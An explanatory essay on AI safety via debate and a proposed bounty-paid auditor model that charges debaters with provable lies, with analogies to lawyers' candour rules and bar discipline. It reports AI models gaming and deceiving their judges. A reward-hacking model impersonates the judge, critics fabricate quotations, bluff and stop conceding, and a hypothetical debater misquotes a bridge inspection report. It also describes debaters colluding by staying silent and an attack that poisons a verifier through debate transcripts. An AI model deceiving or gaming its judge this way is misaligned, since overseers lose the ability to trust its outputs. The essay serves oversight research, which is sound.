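# Auditor Models Paid to Find Deception in AI Debate Transcripts

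## AI debate, and what human advocates risk besides losing

AI safety via debate is a proposed way to supervise AI systems whose work people cannot easily check. Two AI systems, the debaters, argue about a question before a judge, who may be a person or another model, and training rewards each debater according to the judge's verdict. If each debater exposes the other's mistakes, a judge who could not answer the question alone may still be able to pick the better answer.

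In standard AI debate, a debater's reward depends only on the verdict, so one that wins with a false statement earns as much as one that wins honestly, and nobody checks the transcript afterwards. One suggested remedy is an auditor, a separate model that reads the debate record (the transcript and any accompanying sources, quotations and logs), accuses debaters of specific lies, and earns a bounty for each accusation that holds up. The idea borrows from human institutions, where lawyers and witnesses face penalties for lying whether or not their side wins, and some governments pay people who report fraud. Researchers have proposed or tested several parts of the scheme, but apparently nobody has published an experiment that trains such an auditor on debate transcripts.

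### The debate game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, set out the basic game in five steps:

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the whole exchange and decides which debater won.
5. The game is zero-sum: one debater's gain is the other's loss, and each maximises its own chance of winning.

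The debate is mainly a way to train the debaters. Once they have learned from many such games, a user can ask one of them a question and take its opening answer without running the rest of the debate.

The paper's example is a choice of holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. They continue until one of them sees no way to change the judge's mind and resigns. The debaters follow a single line of argument without discussing other considerations, such as the beaches or the February temperatures. If both debaters are strong, the point they chose to dispute is good evidence about all the points they skipped.

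The same trick works on much larger problems. Suppose Alice states how many prime numbers there are below an enormous number, and how many below half of it. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one of the halves is wrong too, and Bob points to that half. Alice splits it again. After enough rounds they are arguing about whether one number is prime, which the judge can check. A judge with modest computing power who watches a perfectly played debate can settle any question in the class PSPACE (problems solvable with a reasonable amount of memory, however long the computation takes). The same judge checking answers directly can settle only questions in NP, the problems whose solutions come with a short proof. Irving and colleagues offer this as an analogy and do not expect real systems to reach all of PSPACE.

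The proposal in "AI Safety via Debate" depends on its central claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." The paper adds that whether this holds in a given setting is an empirical question.

The holiday example shows what happens when it fails. Suppose expedited service really takes six weeks and Bob made up the two-week figure. If Alice knows the true figure and the judge believes her, Bob scores 0, the same as if he had lost honestly. If she doesn't know it, or the judge prefers Bob's confident tone, Bob scores 1 and Alice scores 0, and training makes Bob a little more likely to invent figures next time. If *p* is his chance of winning honestly and *q* is his chance of winning with the lie, lying raises his expected score whenever *q* is greater than *p*. A debater with a bad position, where *p* is close to zero, therefore has almost nothing to lose by lying.

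Elizabeth Barnes and Paul Christiano found a harder version of the problem in 2020, when they tested debate with human debaters. It was the obfuscated argument, which *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) defines as an argument containing a flaw that neither debater can feasibly find. For example, a dishonest debater might claim that a huge composite number is prime, and split the claim into two parts, that the number has no divisor below X and that it has none above X. The honest opponent knows that one part must be false, but reliably saying which would amount to factoring the number. The opponent can say only that there is a mistake somewhere, and a dishonest debater can say the same about a sound argument. Barnes and Christiano thought such arguments were possible for every physics question they had studied. Buhl and colleagues hope to solve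 the problem with a newer protocol, prover-estimator debate, in which one debater breaks a claim into subclaims and the other assigns each a probability, with rewards designed to make obfuscation a losing strategy. The protocol needs a stability assumption, that the conclusion does not depend on tiny changes in those probabilities, and it returns no answer where the assumption fails. Obfuscation is also a problem for an auditor, because there may be no single statement that anyone could prove false.

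### What debate training achieves without an auditor

Experimental results up to 2025 were mixed. According to a summary by Buhl and colleagues, debate made judges more accurate when the debaters had information the judge lacked, but not when they had little or no such advantage.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reports a more demanding test, run at Google DeepMind. The test targeted reward hacking, a known problem in reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a method that uses a judge model's approval as the reward. Over many training steps, the model being trained learns which errors the judge overlooks, so its reward rises while its answers get worse.

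The team used competition-style mathematics problems because a program can compare the final answer with a reference answer. In the RLAIF and debate runs, the team used those reference answers only for measurement, not for the reward. The model in training was of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which the team kept fixed throughout. In the baseline, the model wrote a solution and the judge accepted or rejected it. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic and wrote a short attack on the solution before the judge decided. The judge voted eight times on each solution. If six votes went to the solver, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

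The baseline model quickly hacked its judge. It began inserting commentary that impersonated the judge or an opponent, and 60% of the way through training it did so almost every time. The model trained with debate did not develop these habits, and its judge's decisions tracked correctness for much longer. Peak accuracy on problems outside the training set was 74.7% with debate and 72.6% without. Training directly on the reference answers, which gives a rough ceiling, reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. The gain of two percentage points is small, but Kenton and colleagues care more that accuracy stayed near its peak instead of collapsing, since in a field without reference answers nobody would know when to stop training.

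The critic's behaviour matters more to the case for an auditor. In early trials without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks and won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. Limits of 50 to 150 words fixed this but kept the critic from explaining subtle errors. One version of the critic's prompt included an instruction to confirm correct solutions. The critic often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end, because the reward had overridden the instruction.

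Then the team weakened the judge by switching off its hidden reasoning and keeping its replies under fifty words. The critic responded by bluffing. It routinely fabricated direct quotations or falsely claimed that the solver had misread the question, and these bluffs easily swayed the judge. Giving the solver a rebuttal helped the judge considerably, though the solver used part of it to write in capital letters and make accusations.

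An invented quotation is about the easiest lie to prove, since the original text appears a few lines earlier in the same record. Yet the training had no specific penalty for it. It deducted reward for exceeding the word limit and for malformed output, but for fabrication only if the judge happened to notice.

It is unclear how far these encouraging results generalize. The problems all had checkable answers, the accuracy score ignored the quality of the reasoning, and the paper leaves the effect of debate training on deception to future work. It also describes judge-hacking as the default outcome unless designers restrict the players. In a side experiment, a critic rewarded for convincing the judge of the true verdict learned only slowly, perhaps because the judge was noisy or stubborn, so arguing for the truth was not enough to make the critic persuasive.

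### What a lawyer risks apart from the verdict

The word limit has a counterpart in the law of evidence. Under Rule 403 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, a court may exclude relevant evidence if the danger of misleading or confusing the jury substantially outweighs its value as proof. Many other rules also exclude evidence because the people who decide the facts have known weaknesses. Designers of AI debate could borrow more from this law by training debaters to avoid certain kinds of argument, or by having a mediator remove such arguments before the judge reads them. But a short, relevant, confidently stated falsehood can pass through these filters. Courts also guard against such falsehoods by penalizing the speaker.

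Witnesses who lie under oath can be prosecuted for perjury. Lawyers usually argue without testifying, so a professional duty of candour applies to them instead. Rule 3.3 of the American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct sets out this duty, and states adopt the rules with changes. Under the Kansas version, *Rule 3.3 Candor Toward the Tribunal* (Kansas Courts), a lawyer must not knowingly make a false statement of fact or law to a court, and must correct any material one already made. Lawyers must also disclose directly adverse legal authority that the other side has missed. If a client has given false evidence and refuses to correct it, the lawyer may have to tell the court, even if this breaks the client's confidence and exposes the client to a possible perjury charge. The duty lasts until the appeal is over.

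Because the rule covers only what a lawyer does "knowingly", a lawyer who reasonably believes that evidence is false, but does not know it, may still present it, although a court can infer knowledge from the circumstances. Lawyers face a stricter standard when they assert facts themselves. They must know the assertion is true, or believe it after a reasonably diligent inquiry. An AI debater, by comparison, both argues a side like an advocate and vouches for facts like a witness, and in some experiments it must defend an answer that the experimenters know is wrong.

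Rule 8.3 requires lawyers to report a colleague when they know of a violation that raises a substantial question about that colleague's honesty. The official comment in Nebraska Judicial Branch's *§ 3-508.3. Reporting professional misconduct* gives two reasons that apply equally well to debate transcripts. An apparently isolated violation may belong to a pattern that only an investigation can uncover, and reporting matters most where the victim is unlikely to discover the offence. The same comment notes that many jurisdictions once required lawyers to report every violation, but this "proved to be unenforceable". The current, narrower duty requires actual knowledge, as ABA Journal notes in *Should it be an ethical obligation to report other lawyers*, and it varies by state. The law journal article *Reputation and the Rules* describes some versions as "effectively a weak suggestion".

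Penalties for lawyers in Washington State range from admonition through reprimand and suspension to disbarment, and all leave a permanent public record, according to Washington State Bar News' *2024 Snapshot > WSBA Discipline System Annual Report* (2025).

### How often complaints end in discipline

California rarely disciplines lawyers. In the year to June 2025 the state's disciplinary prosecutors opened a record 21,205 cases and obtained discipline against 154 lawyers, down from 229 the year before, according to the State Bar of California's *Annual Discipline Report, Fiscal Year 2025* (2025). Of those 154 lawyers, 69 lost their licences and 58 served actual suspensions. Another 745 minor cases ended in warning letters or diversion agreements, which do not count as discipline. About seven lawyers were disciplined for every thousand cases opened, but this ratio is crude because cases often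 finish in a later year than they began and some concern people who are not lawyers. The 154 were about one in 1,800 of the 278,430 licensed lawyers reported in the State Bar of California's *State Bar Releases 2025 Digital Annual Report*.

Older national figures are higher but still low. Lawyers Mutual's *Check Out These ABA Stats on Lawyer Discipline Nationwide*, an insurer's summary of ABA data, lists 83,073 complaints in 2018 and 2,872 lawyers publicly disciplined. *After the Complaint* (The Practice, 2026) reports that the Massachusetts intake office handled 3,773 complaints in 2025 and referred about 5% for formal investigation.

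These figures show a system that acts on few cases and takes a long time over the serious ones. California cases that reached the State Bar Court took 757 days on average, up from 517 five years earlier. Drexel Bradshaw's case, which involved a San Francisco-area trustee, is an example of a long one. The figures don't measure how many lies to courts go unpunished, because complaints often concern neglect or unreturned calls, and some come from clients who misunderstood their lawyer.

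Bradshaw was a lawyer who managed an elderly client's assets as her trustee, and prosecutors filed charges against him in 2016. A first panel recommended disbarment. A review panel cleared him in 2018, then proposed a six-month suspension in 2023. The state Supreme Court ordered his disbarment in July 2025, partly for wilful misrepresentations to several courts.

Discipline may also move the problem elsewhere. The Practice cites research by Kyle Rozema, who found that disciplined lawyers often leave firms for solo or small-group practice, where they have less oversight and clients who may know less about the law. Discipline also depends on spending, which ranged from over $400 per lawyer in California and Hawaii to under $100 in Ohio and South Dakota in a 2023 ABA survey.

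The system is currently being tested by lawyers who use AI tools to write briefs and file them with citations to nonexistent cases. NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles* (2026) describes *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, a family winery dispute in which three briefs contained 15 fake citations and eight fabricated quotations. Many such lawyers failed to check their citations and did not set out to lie, so these cases test how the system handles provable falsehood more than how it handles intent to deceive.

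Courts' responses to lawyers who misuse AI vary widely. A federal judge in Maine ordered only a training course and new office procedures, according to Bloomberg Law's *Lawyer Who Misused AI Issued Non-Monetary Sanctions by Judge* (2026). An Ohio judge found two lawyers in contempt, imposed $7,500 in sanctions and referred them for discipline, according to Mealey's (2026). Another court ordered a lawyer to pay more than $55,000 in opposing counsel's fees and recommended that the Alabama State Bar find the lawyer incompetent to practise, according to UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist*.

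Courts intend these penalties to deter, but there is little sign yet that they do. Vaquill AI's *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* (2026), a vendor's count from a public database, lists 14 US decisions involving a lawyer in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to early October. The rise does not prove that sanctions fail, because lawyers' use of AI and courts' alertness presumably grew over the same period.

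In September 2025 an appeal court fined a lawyer $10,000 for fabricated citations and quotations but refused to award fees to the other side. The opposing lawyers had not alerted the court and apparently learned of the fabrications only from the court's own order, ABA Journal reports. Anyone with a legal database could have exposed them in minutes. The case bears directly on the central claim of debate because it shows that an adversary with a motive to refute a falsehood can still miss it, and a third reader of the record would then have to catch it.

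Bar discipline nevertheless gives lawyers a reason not to lie that standard debate does not give debaters. A lawyer with a hopeless case who lies to the court can lose a licence as well as the case, and discipline can follow even after the verdict. A debater has no licence, so its penalty would have to be a deduction from its training reward. That deduction need not take 757 days, and a model could read every record instead of waiting for a complaint. Proving the lie would be no easier, because someone would still have to establish that the statement was false and, if the rule follows the bar's, that the debater knew it.

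## How an auditor paid by bounty would work, and who has proposed it

Nobody seems to have described a complete procedure for auditing debates by bounty, but a hypothetical debate shows how the parts might work together.

A town wants to know whether 40-tonne lorries can safely cross its old bridge today. Debater A says yes and Debater B says no. Both have the engineers' inspection report, which contains the sentence "The bridge can carry 40-tonne lorries once the council has replaced the eastern bearings." That work is due next year. In its second turn, Debater A quotes the sentence as "The bridge can carry 40-tonne lorries now that the council has replaced the eastern bearings." Debater B doesn't notice the change because it is focused on arguing that the report is out of date. The judge sees the quotation but not the report, and decides for Debater A. Debater A scores 1 and Debater B scores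 0.

### From the debate record to the ruling

The operator first decides which records to audit. A model can read all of them with little effort, but judging whether its accusations are right takes more, especially if people do it. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) examines a similar setup outside debate, in which a lie detector screens every response and sends the suspicious ones to expensive labellers who can recognise a lie. Most debate records would come from training, so an audit would matter mainly for its effect on what the debaters learn.

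The auditor's record has to include the debaters' sources as well as the transcript. With the transcript alone, the auditor could catch a debater misquoting its opponent's previous turn, but it couldn't tell that the sentence about the bridge had been altered. With the inspection report, it could find the change with one text search. The debater prompt in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) required a web address with each piece of highlighted evidence and warned of deductions for misrepresenting evidence. It also mentioned that the judge might have limited access to evidence, which would make the deduction hard to apply when the judge couldn't open the source.

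Debaters often reason privately before they speak, and the auditor might see that reasoning too. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) uses a prompt that separates private thinking from the argument, and the judge sees only the argument. Kenton and colleagues also hid debaters' thoughts from the judge and the other player. In one prompt, they told a debater to make the judge reach the wrong conclusion and left it free to lie and fabricate arguments. If Debater A's private reasoning included "bearings still original, change the wording", the auditor would have evidence of intent that comparing texts could not supply. But penalties based on private reasoning may teach debaters to keep incriminating thoughts out of it.

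*AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deception by AI agents that use software tools, offers a good template for the charge the auditor must write. Its auditor checks each finished run against a log of what the agent did. For every misleading event, the auditor records one main type of deception, the evidence, the turn where the misleading report appears, and whether a later correction resolved it. The types include falsification (an explicit claim that the log contradicts) and equivocation (evasive or downplaying wording about a serious problem the agent had already observed). The auditor also sees a second run of the same task without the pressure to deceive, but only for context. The evidence for each claim must come from that claim's own run.

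On that model, the charge against Debater A would contain the following:

- Statement: the quotation in Debater A's second turn.
- Type: falsification.
- Evidence: the original sentence, with its page number, and the schedule that puts the bearing work in next year.
- Correction: none in any later turn.

A suspicion score would be much less useful. EleutherAI's *aletheia retrospective* describes a lie-detection contest in which the detectors gave each transcript a number and a yes-or-no decision. These are convenient for measuring detectors, but a debater couldn't tell from them which statement to defend. EleutherAI also notes that deception by omission or distorted reporting, without any clearly false claim, is harder to label and detect. If Debater A had stopped its quotation after "lorries", every quoted word would have been genuine, and the auditor would have had to prove that the missing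 condition mattered.

Debater A should get a chance to reply, because the auditor may have made a mistake, such as checking the quotation against an older edition of the report. A copy of the debater could read the charge and answer within a word limit. For example, it might answer that the maintenance log shows a payment for new bearings in March. The auditor might then respond that the log shows a purchase but no installation, and that the quotation was wrong in any case. Designers must decide whether the auditor can also bring charges over lies in the reply, because otherwise Debater A could lie there without penalty.

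The adjudicator then rules. A program could do much of this work here, though some automatic checks would do it badly. *Beyond Self-Critique* (2026) describes a system that checks research claims after several models have debated them. One check estimates the probability that the source passage entails the claim. The other measures how similar the two passages are in subject and flags scores below 0.50, although the paper warns that a score below this threshold doesn't by itself establish that a citation is fabricated. In this case, the similarity check would probably make the opposite error and pass the altered sentence, because the two sentences about the bridge share almost every word. A word-by-word comparison would catch the change, and a person could see within seconds that replacing "once" with "now that" changes the answer.

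The adjudicator also needs a way to leave a charge undecided. *AgentDecept* keeps abstentions and judging errors separate from runs it counts as non-deceptive. An auditing scheme that treated every undecided charge as proof of honesty would reward lies that are too confusing to resolve.

If the adjudicator upholds the charge, the auditor collects its bounty and Debater A loses some reward. If the adjudicator rejects it, the auditor should lose something, because otherwise it has an incentive to make accusations indiscriminately. The right amounts are a separate problem, and so is what Debater B should receive. Standard debate is zero-sum, and a penalty on Debater A alone would change that. Giving Debater B the reward that Debater A loses would keep the debate zero-sum, but it would also reward Debater B even though it failed to detect the lie.

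Finally, somebody has to decide what happens to the verdict. If it stands, the town is left with a bad answer. Reversing it automatically is also risky, because a debater can lie in support of a correct answer. If workers had fitted the bearings after the engineers wrote their report, Debater A would have been right about the bridge but would still have misquoted the report. Irving and colleagues accepted a similar drawback when they suggested telling the judge to punish misleading behaviour that the other player exposes, even if the game then fails to answer the original question. With an audit after the debate, a new judge can more carefully correct the verdict by reading the same transcript with the quotation fixed. In the bridge debate, that judge would probably choose Debater B.

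### The three closest proposals

Karnofsky (2022), in *How might we align transformative AI if it’s developed very soon?*, imagines a company that is about to build extremely powerful AI and has six months to two years to make it safe. He recommends "AI checks and balances", in which models with different abilities and incentives examine one another.

Tom Davidson made a second proposal, which first appeared in an unsigned draft dated 7 October 2022, *Let’s use AI to harden human defenses against AI manipulation?* (2022). The signed version, *Let’s use AI to harden human defenses against AI manipulation* (Davidson, 2023), appeared on the forum LessWrong in May 2023 and describes how models could discover manipulation techniques and help people recognise them.

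*A Proposal for AI Alignment* (2023), another LessWrong post, proposes the most courtroom-like structure. A Police model accuses the main model, called the Agent, of misconduct. A Defendant model defends the Agent, and a Judge settles their disagreements.

| | Karnofsky | Davidson | *A Proposal for AI Alignment* |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the accuser sees | Other models' outputs, and possibly their internal states | Debates and other dialogue, and possibly internal states | The Agent's inputs and outputs |
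| Who rules | A person, perhaps with AI help | A person, who also checks random samples of the detectors' work | A person, after an optional early stage with a trained model |
| What earns the accuser a reward | Flagging deception, with no exact rule | Persuading a person, or naming a technique that a person agrees is present | Successfully punishing the Agent |
| Penalty for a false charge | Especially large for some models | Not specified | Police loses when the Judge sides with Defendant |
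| Reply to the charge | Not specified | Debate between critic and accused | Defendant takes the Agent's side |
| What happens to the original result | Not specified | Detectors help before the verdict | The system blocks the bad output |

Karnofsky's proposal is the loosest of the three, but it usefully separates two jobs. Designers could train some models to find the best available argument that another model is being deceptive, and others to judge whether it is and explain why. The first job resembles a prosecutor's and works well if the adjudicator can tell good charges from bad ones. The second provides an extra check when the adjudicator is confused. He would also penalize some models especially heavily for false alarms and others for missed problems. A single warning from a model that rarely raises false alarms could then justify action, while warnings from a model that raises them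 more often could still help investigators decide where to look.

He thinks such a watchdog could work without being generally smarter than people. It needs only whatever unusual abilities the accused model has, since those let the accused see chances to deceive that people miss. It also doesn't have to catch every deception, because even a small rise in the chance of detection could make deception much less worthwhile. His main worry is that when one model accuses another of deception, people may not know which of them is lying. He argues that if such disputes overwhelmed people, that would at least be good evidence of a serious problem.

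Davidson's proposal is closer to debate. He mentions rewarding one model for persuading a person that another is being manipulative, which is nearly a bounty, but he treats this as a standard approach and spends most of the post on a complementary one. In that approach, researchers first train a "persuader" to convince people of statements already known to be true or false, and allow it to manipulate them. An "analyser" then identifies the persuader's tricks in terms people can understand, and more limited "detectors" learn to recognise them. The persuader trains again against people who have the detectors' help, and the cycle repeats until the persuader stops finding new tricks.

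These detectors look for persuasion techniques, whereas a bounty auditor has to prove that a specific statement is deceptive. An appeal to emotion can accompany a true claim, and Debater A's misquotation reads like a sober citation of evidence. Davidson suggests that detectors might report, for example, that deceptive models used a technique three times as often as truthful ones in similar contexts. Such a figure could help an auditor choose which records to read closely, but it wouldn't be enough to support a charge.

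His version of cross-examination would give better evidence. He would rerun a model from just before a suspicious decision, with one relevant fact changed, to see whether its stated reason still explains its choice. In the bridge debate, an auditor could rerun Debater A's second turn many times, with half the copies assigned to argue that the bridge is unsafe. If those copies quoted the sentence correctly while the others kept changing it, it would be hard to believe that Debater A had misquoted it by accident.

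Davidson acknowledges that his method won't scale to superintelligent AI and can't catch a model that manipulates by tactically leaving things out. Wei Dai, a commenter, asked how it would handle philosophical questions, where nobody has a reliable list of true and false statements for training. A bounty auditor would face the same difficulty, except with charges such as misquotation, which an adjudicator can check without knowing which debater is right.

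*A Proposal for AI Alignment* has the clearest reward rule. When Police and Defendant disagree, the Judge rewards whichever was right and punishes the other, so Police is punished for a false charge. But the post doesn't require Police to cite evidence, so in the bridge debate Police could object to Debater A's whole turn without pointing out the changed words. The Agent's defence also comes from a separate model whose reward depends on winning.

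A commenter argued that the proposal is circular. If developers know how to build an aligned judge, one that reliably pursues what they want, they could use the same method on the Agent and skip the rest of the proposal. If they don't, the judge needs another judge, and so on. The proposal's author replied that a trained model would serve as judge only early in training, as an optional convenience. After that, a person would judge, and the other models would save that person from reviewing every output.

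This reply answers part of the objection. Developers can use a human judge without first working out how to build an aligned one, and the arrangement could save labour. But the disputes that reach the person are likely to be difficult, and the post gives no evidence that people would decide them correctly. The objection is weakest for charges like the one against Debater A, because comparing two sentences requires much less judgment than deciding whether a bridge is safe. It is much stronger for charges about complicated technical arguments. The same commenter doubted that opposing rewards make cooperation impossible, since models might prefer an outcome in which nobody is punished, and asked for test results, but the post contains none.

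### A missing experiment

A further, limited search of the web and recent research papers found no experiment that trains an auditor on debate transcripts and pays it for proven lies. Two papers on debate use the word "auditor" for something else. In *The Confident Liar* (2026), the Auditor is a critic inside the debate, prompted to find weaknesses in an essay, check a mathematical derivation step by step, or challenge the evidence for a factual answer. It has no separate bounty.

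*Black-Box Auditing of Epistemic Reliability in Multi-Agent Debate Distillation* (2026) concerns a verifier, a model that learns from debate transcripts. An attacker controls the debater defending the correct answer and shapes its arguments so that the verifier later fails at a different, hidden task. The auditor questions the verifier before and after this training instead of bringing charges against the debaters. The attack suggests a limit on the bounty scheme, because an auditor looking for individual lies might find nothing to charge in a transcript that still does harm.

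### What an auditor adds to an opponent

Debater B already had a strong reason to expose the misquotation, because exposing it would probably have won the debate. To avoid the expense of a separate auditor, designers could try to improve Debater B or reward it extra for each lie it proves.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that more criticism helps by itself. In tests on code and logic problems, a single independent critique provided most of debate's benefit, and removing the rebuttal rounds made no measurable difference. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at classifying answers and the judge treated the critic's speeches as claims to verify. It had no effect in two of the five model pairings, where judges' rates of checking fell by tens of percentage points once a critic joined. A persuasive auditor could make an adjudicator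 similarly careless. The auditor is worth having only if it finds things that opponents miss or have no reason to mention.

The auditor could have more time than the debaters. A debater with a limit of 150 words may use them all on one objection, while an auditor could check every quotation in the record. But designers could get most of this advantage by giving Debater B more time to check sources before it speaks. Extra time also does little against obfuscated arguments. Buhl and colleagues point out that a dishonest debater can use these to force a draw in classic debate.

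The rules of debate leave a more serious gap. Under the rules Irving and colleagues proposed, a debater can win by exposing a flaw in just one of the opponent's arguments. If Debater A told five lies, Debater B might expose the most damaging one and win, and Debater A would face no extra penalty for the other four. An auditor paid a bounty for each proven lie would have a reason to find all five.

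The auditor also has the advantage of seeing many debates. Debater B sees one altered quotation, which could be a copying error. An auditor that reads a thousand records might find forty such alterations, each favouring the debater who made it. It might also find Debater A describing the same bearings as sound in one debate and failing in another. The bar's reporting duty rests partly on the same reasoning. A pattern can't prove that any particular statement is false. An opponent with access to the archive could search it too, but it earns its reward from the current debate and would gain little from exposing a pattern that can't sway the current judge.

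An auditor isn't neutral just because it has no stake in the verdict. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) explains that to act as a neutral magistrate, an AI would need a direct incentive to seek truth, and how to provide one is the problem that debate was meant to solve. A bounty gives the auditor a stake in convicting debaters, innocent or not. The auditor does have a more limited advantage over Debater B, because it can profit from charging either side and its success depends on a specific statement instead of the whole question about the bridge.

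The best argument for a separate auditor is that both debaters may accept the same lie. Suppose both describe the inspection report as independent, although its title page shows that a haulage company paid for it. Debater A relies on the report for its main claim, and Debater B relies on its passage about cracks in the parapet. Either debater would damage its own case by revealing who paid, so both may keep quiet, even without a secret agreement.

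In some debate protocols, the verifier examines only disputed claims. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) studies one in which a prover reports probabilities for successive steps of a computation, and a cross-examiner can stop the debate to challenge a step. The verifier then rules on that step alone. If the cross-examiner never objects, the prover wins. Checking only the challenged step saves a great deal of work, as long as the cross-examiner is able and willing to object.

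Debaters may also agree on something false because they learned the same mistake. *TRACE* (2026), a proposed method for making AI agents' reasoning easier to audit, treats agreement among models as weak evidence unless newly audited evidence supports it. This applies even to models from different companies, because their training data overlap. An auditor built from a similar model could have learned the same mistake, so it would need to check shared claims against the sources, such as the title page of the report in the bridge debate.

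## What counts as a punishable lie when one debater must defend the wrong answer

Experimenters often assign debaters their sides in advance, so one debater must defend a wrong answer. Suppose the operator of the bridge debate had told Debater A to argue that 40-tonne lorries can cross today, then deducted reward for every false statement. Debater A would lose reward just for stating its assigned answer. It would soon learn to say as little as possible, leaving Debater B with no opposing arguments to practise against.

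Abram Demski, in *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, describes this as a general problem with zero-sum debate. The intended outcome of training is that the first debater gives the best answer and the second finds a plausible lie, so "we can't apply outside penalties for liars". He imagines a tool that could look inside a model and detect when it is planning to deceive. Penalizing the deception it found would be fine if the designers wanted both debaters to be honest. In ordinary debate, it might stop training from making any progress, because one debater has to lie to play its part. An auditor would see only the transcript and catch less, but its penalties could have the same effect.

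### A scoring rule that makes conceding worthwhile

Demski proposed changing the payoffs. In his version, one debater opens with a proposal, and the two then take turns until the debate stops at random or neither has more to say. Points accumulate over the debate. After each turn, the judge decides whether the new statement would defeat the previous one if nobody answered it. If so, the speaker gains 1 point and the opponent loses 2. A concession or an unconvincing reply scores 0.

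The bridge debate might go like this under his rule:

| Turn | Statement | Debater A's total | Debater B's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A: lorries can cross today | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | B: the report first requires new bearings | −2 | +1 |
| 3 | A, lying: workers fitted them in March | −1 | −1 |
| 4 | B: the log shows a purchase but no installation | −3 | 0 |
| 5 | A concedes | −3 | 0 |

If Debater A had conceded at turn 3, it would have finished on −2, so the lie lowered its final score by one point. But if the debate had stopped right after the lie, Debater A would have finished on −1, one point better than conceding. Let *r* be the probability that the debate continues and Debater B rebuts the lie convincingly. Ignoring any later turns, lying changes Debater A's expected score by 1 − 2*r*, while conceding leaves it unchanged. Lying raises the expected score only when *r* is below one half.

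With a zero-sum penalty of 1 point instead of 2, the expected change would be 1 − *r*, which is never negative. A losing debater would always have reason to try another lie, hoping to get the last word. Demski therefore wanted a rebuttal to take more points from the debater being rebutted than it gave to the one making it.

### The argument for keeping debate zero-sum

Vojtěch Kovařík, in *AI Unsafety via Non-Zero-Sum Debate* (2020), had already argued that changes of this kind would probably break debate. He imagines a debater that notices a fatal but hard-to-explain flaw in its opponent's proposal. Pointing it out would raise the debater's chance of winning by 5%, but with a 10% chance of confusing the judge. The debater will mention the flaw if a confused judge declares a draw, but will keep quiet if a confused judge means that both debaters lose. More generally, he warns that once the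 debaters' combined reward can vary, they may have to choose between exposing flaws and protecting that total.

His example penalizes both debaters for an unclear debate rather than one debater for a proven lie, but his general warning does apply to Demski's rule. In the table, every successful rebuttal, true or false, lowers the combined score by 1, so two debaters that never challenged each other would keep a combined score of 0. Demski accepted that the criticism was relevant when debaters are not already honest. He also noted that honest debaters would concede as soon as the rules allowed, so the designers couldn't tell from a short, polite debate whether anything had gone wrong.

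Rohin Shah raised the more damaging objection in the comments on Demski's post. At turn 4, Debater B must decide whether to expose the lie about the bearings. Doing so earns 1 point but risks losing 2 if Debater A invents another convincing reply. If the chance of that is above one half, Debater B does better to let the lie stand. Demski agreed that this was "really bad" and that keeping the chance below one half in every case was a high bar.

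Shah also argued that if every statement, honest or dishonest, has some convincing rebuttal, no scoring rule based on the judge's reactions can make honesty the only equilibrium. (In an equilibrium, neither debater can gain by changing strategy alone.) Demski later added a note to the post conceding that he had not given much of an argument for preferring payoffs that aren't zero-sum. An auditor can escape Shah's objection only if the adjudicator checks charges against something outside the argument, such as the maintenance log, instead of treating the auditor as one more speaker and siding with whoever sounds better.

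The discussion also weakened Demski's original point. Under the rules of Irving and colleagues, debaters who answer at the same time can both give the true answer. Demski accepted that this was an equilibrium but called it extremely weak, because a debater with nothing honest left to say would lose nothing by lying. A modest penalty for proven lies could break the tie in favour of conceding, but not if the rules forbid conceding or changing sides.

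### Choosing a side, or conceding

Many experiments forbid debaters to concede. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, told their debaters that they could not concede or abandon their stance. Removing such an instruction may not be enough, since Kenton and colleagues' critic was free to concede but rarely did by the end of training. Conceding has to earn more reward than a lie that someone might catch. If it does, debates will be shorter, and models will get less practice at exposing dishonest objections.

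The other option is to let debaters choose their own sides. Carro and colleagues tested how models use that choice on subjective questions, mostly moral dilemmas, such as whether a scientist should keep working on an invention that the military will probably use for mass destruction. The debaters were OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, all since superseded. The team put 300 scenarios to each model five times and took its most common answer as its belief. They then reworded the scenarios and kept the 145 on which every model stayed consistent.

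Before a debate, one model read a description of the judge and picked a side. The team had written the description so that the judge would probably disagree with the model's own belief. All four models often switched to the side they expected the judge to favour, but they rarely switched without a description. The opponent had to argue the other side. A debater's choice of side is therefore poor evidence of what it believes, and even when one debater chooses, the other is assigned its position.

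The team next ran every pairing of the four models on all 145 scenarios, giving each debater three turns of about 200 words. The judge was a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, instructed to be objective rather than play the character in the description. In one format, the debaters spoke simultaneously and each model argued both sides of every question. The team rated the models on the Elo scale used in chess, where the gap between two ratings predicts how often one player beats the other. o3 scored +110.7, Claude Sonnet 4 +12.9, GPT-4o −35.3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash −88.3. The gap between o3 and Gemini predicts a win rate of about 76% for o3, which won 80% of the time.

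All four models had higher ratings when they argued for what they believed. Carro and colleagues take this as support for the idea that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie, but the support is fairly weak. On average, the judge chose the same side of a question in 84.5% of its decisions, even though the debater arguing for it changed. If the judge shared the debaters' moral views, a model defending its own belief was also defending the judge's, and the experiment can't separate these two advantages. In a second format, where the debaters spoke in turn, the judge strongly favoured the second speaker in five of the six pairings, which gives some support to Demski's worry about the last word.

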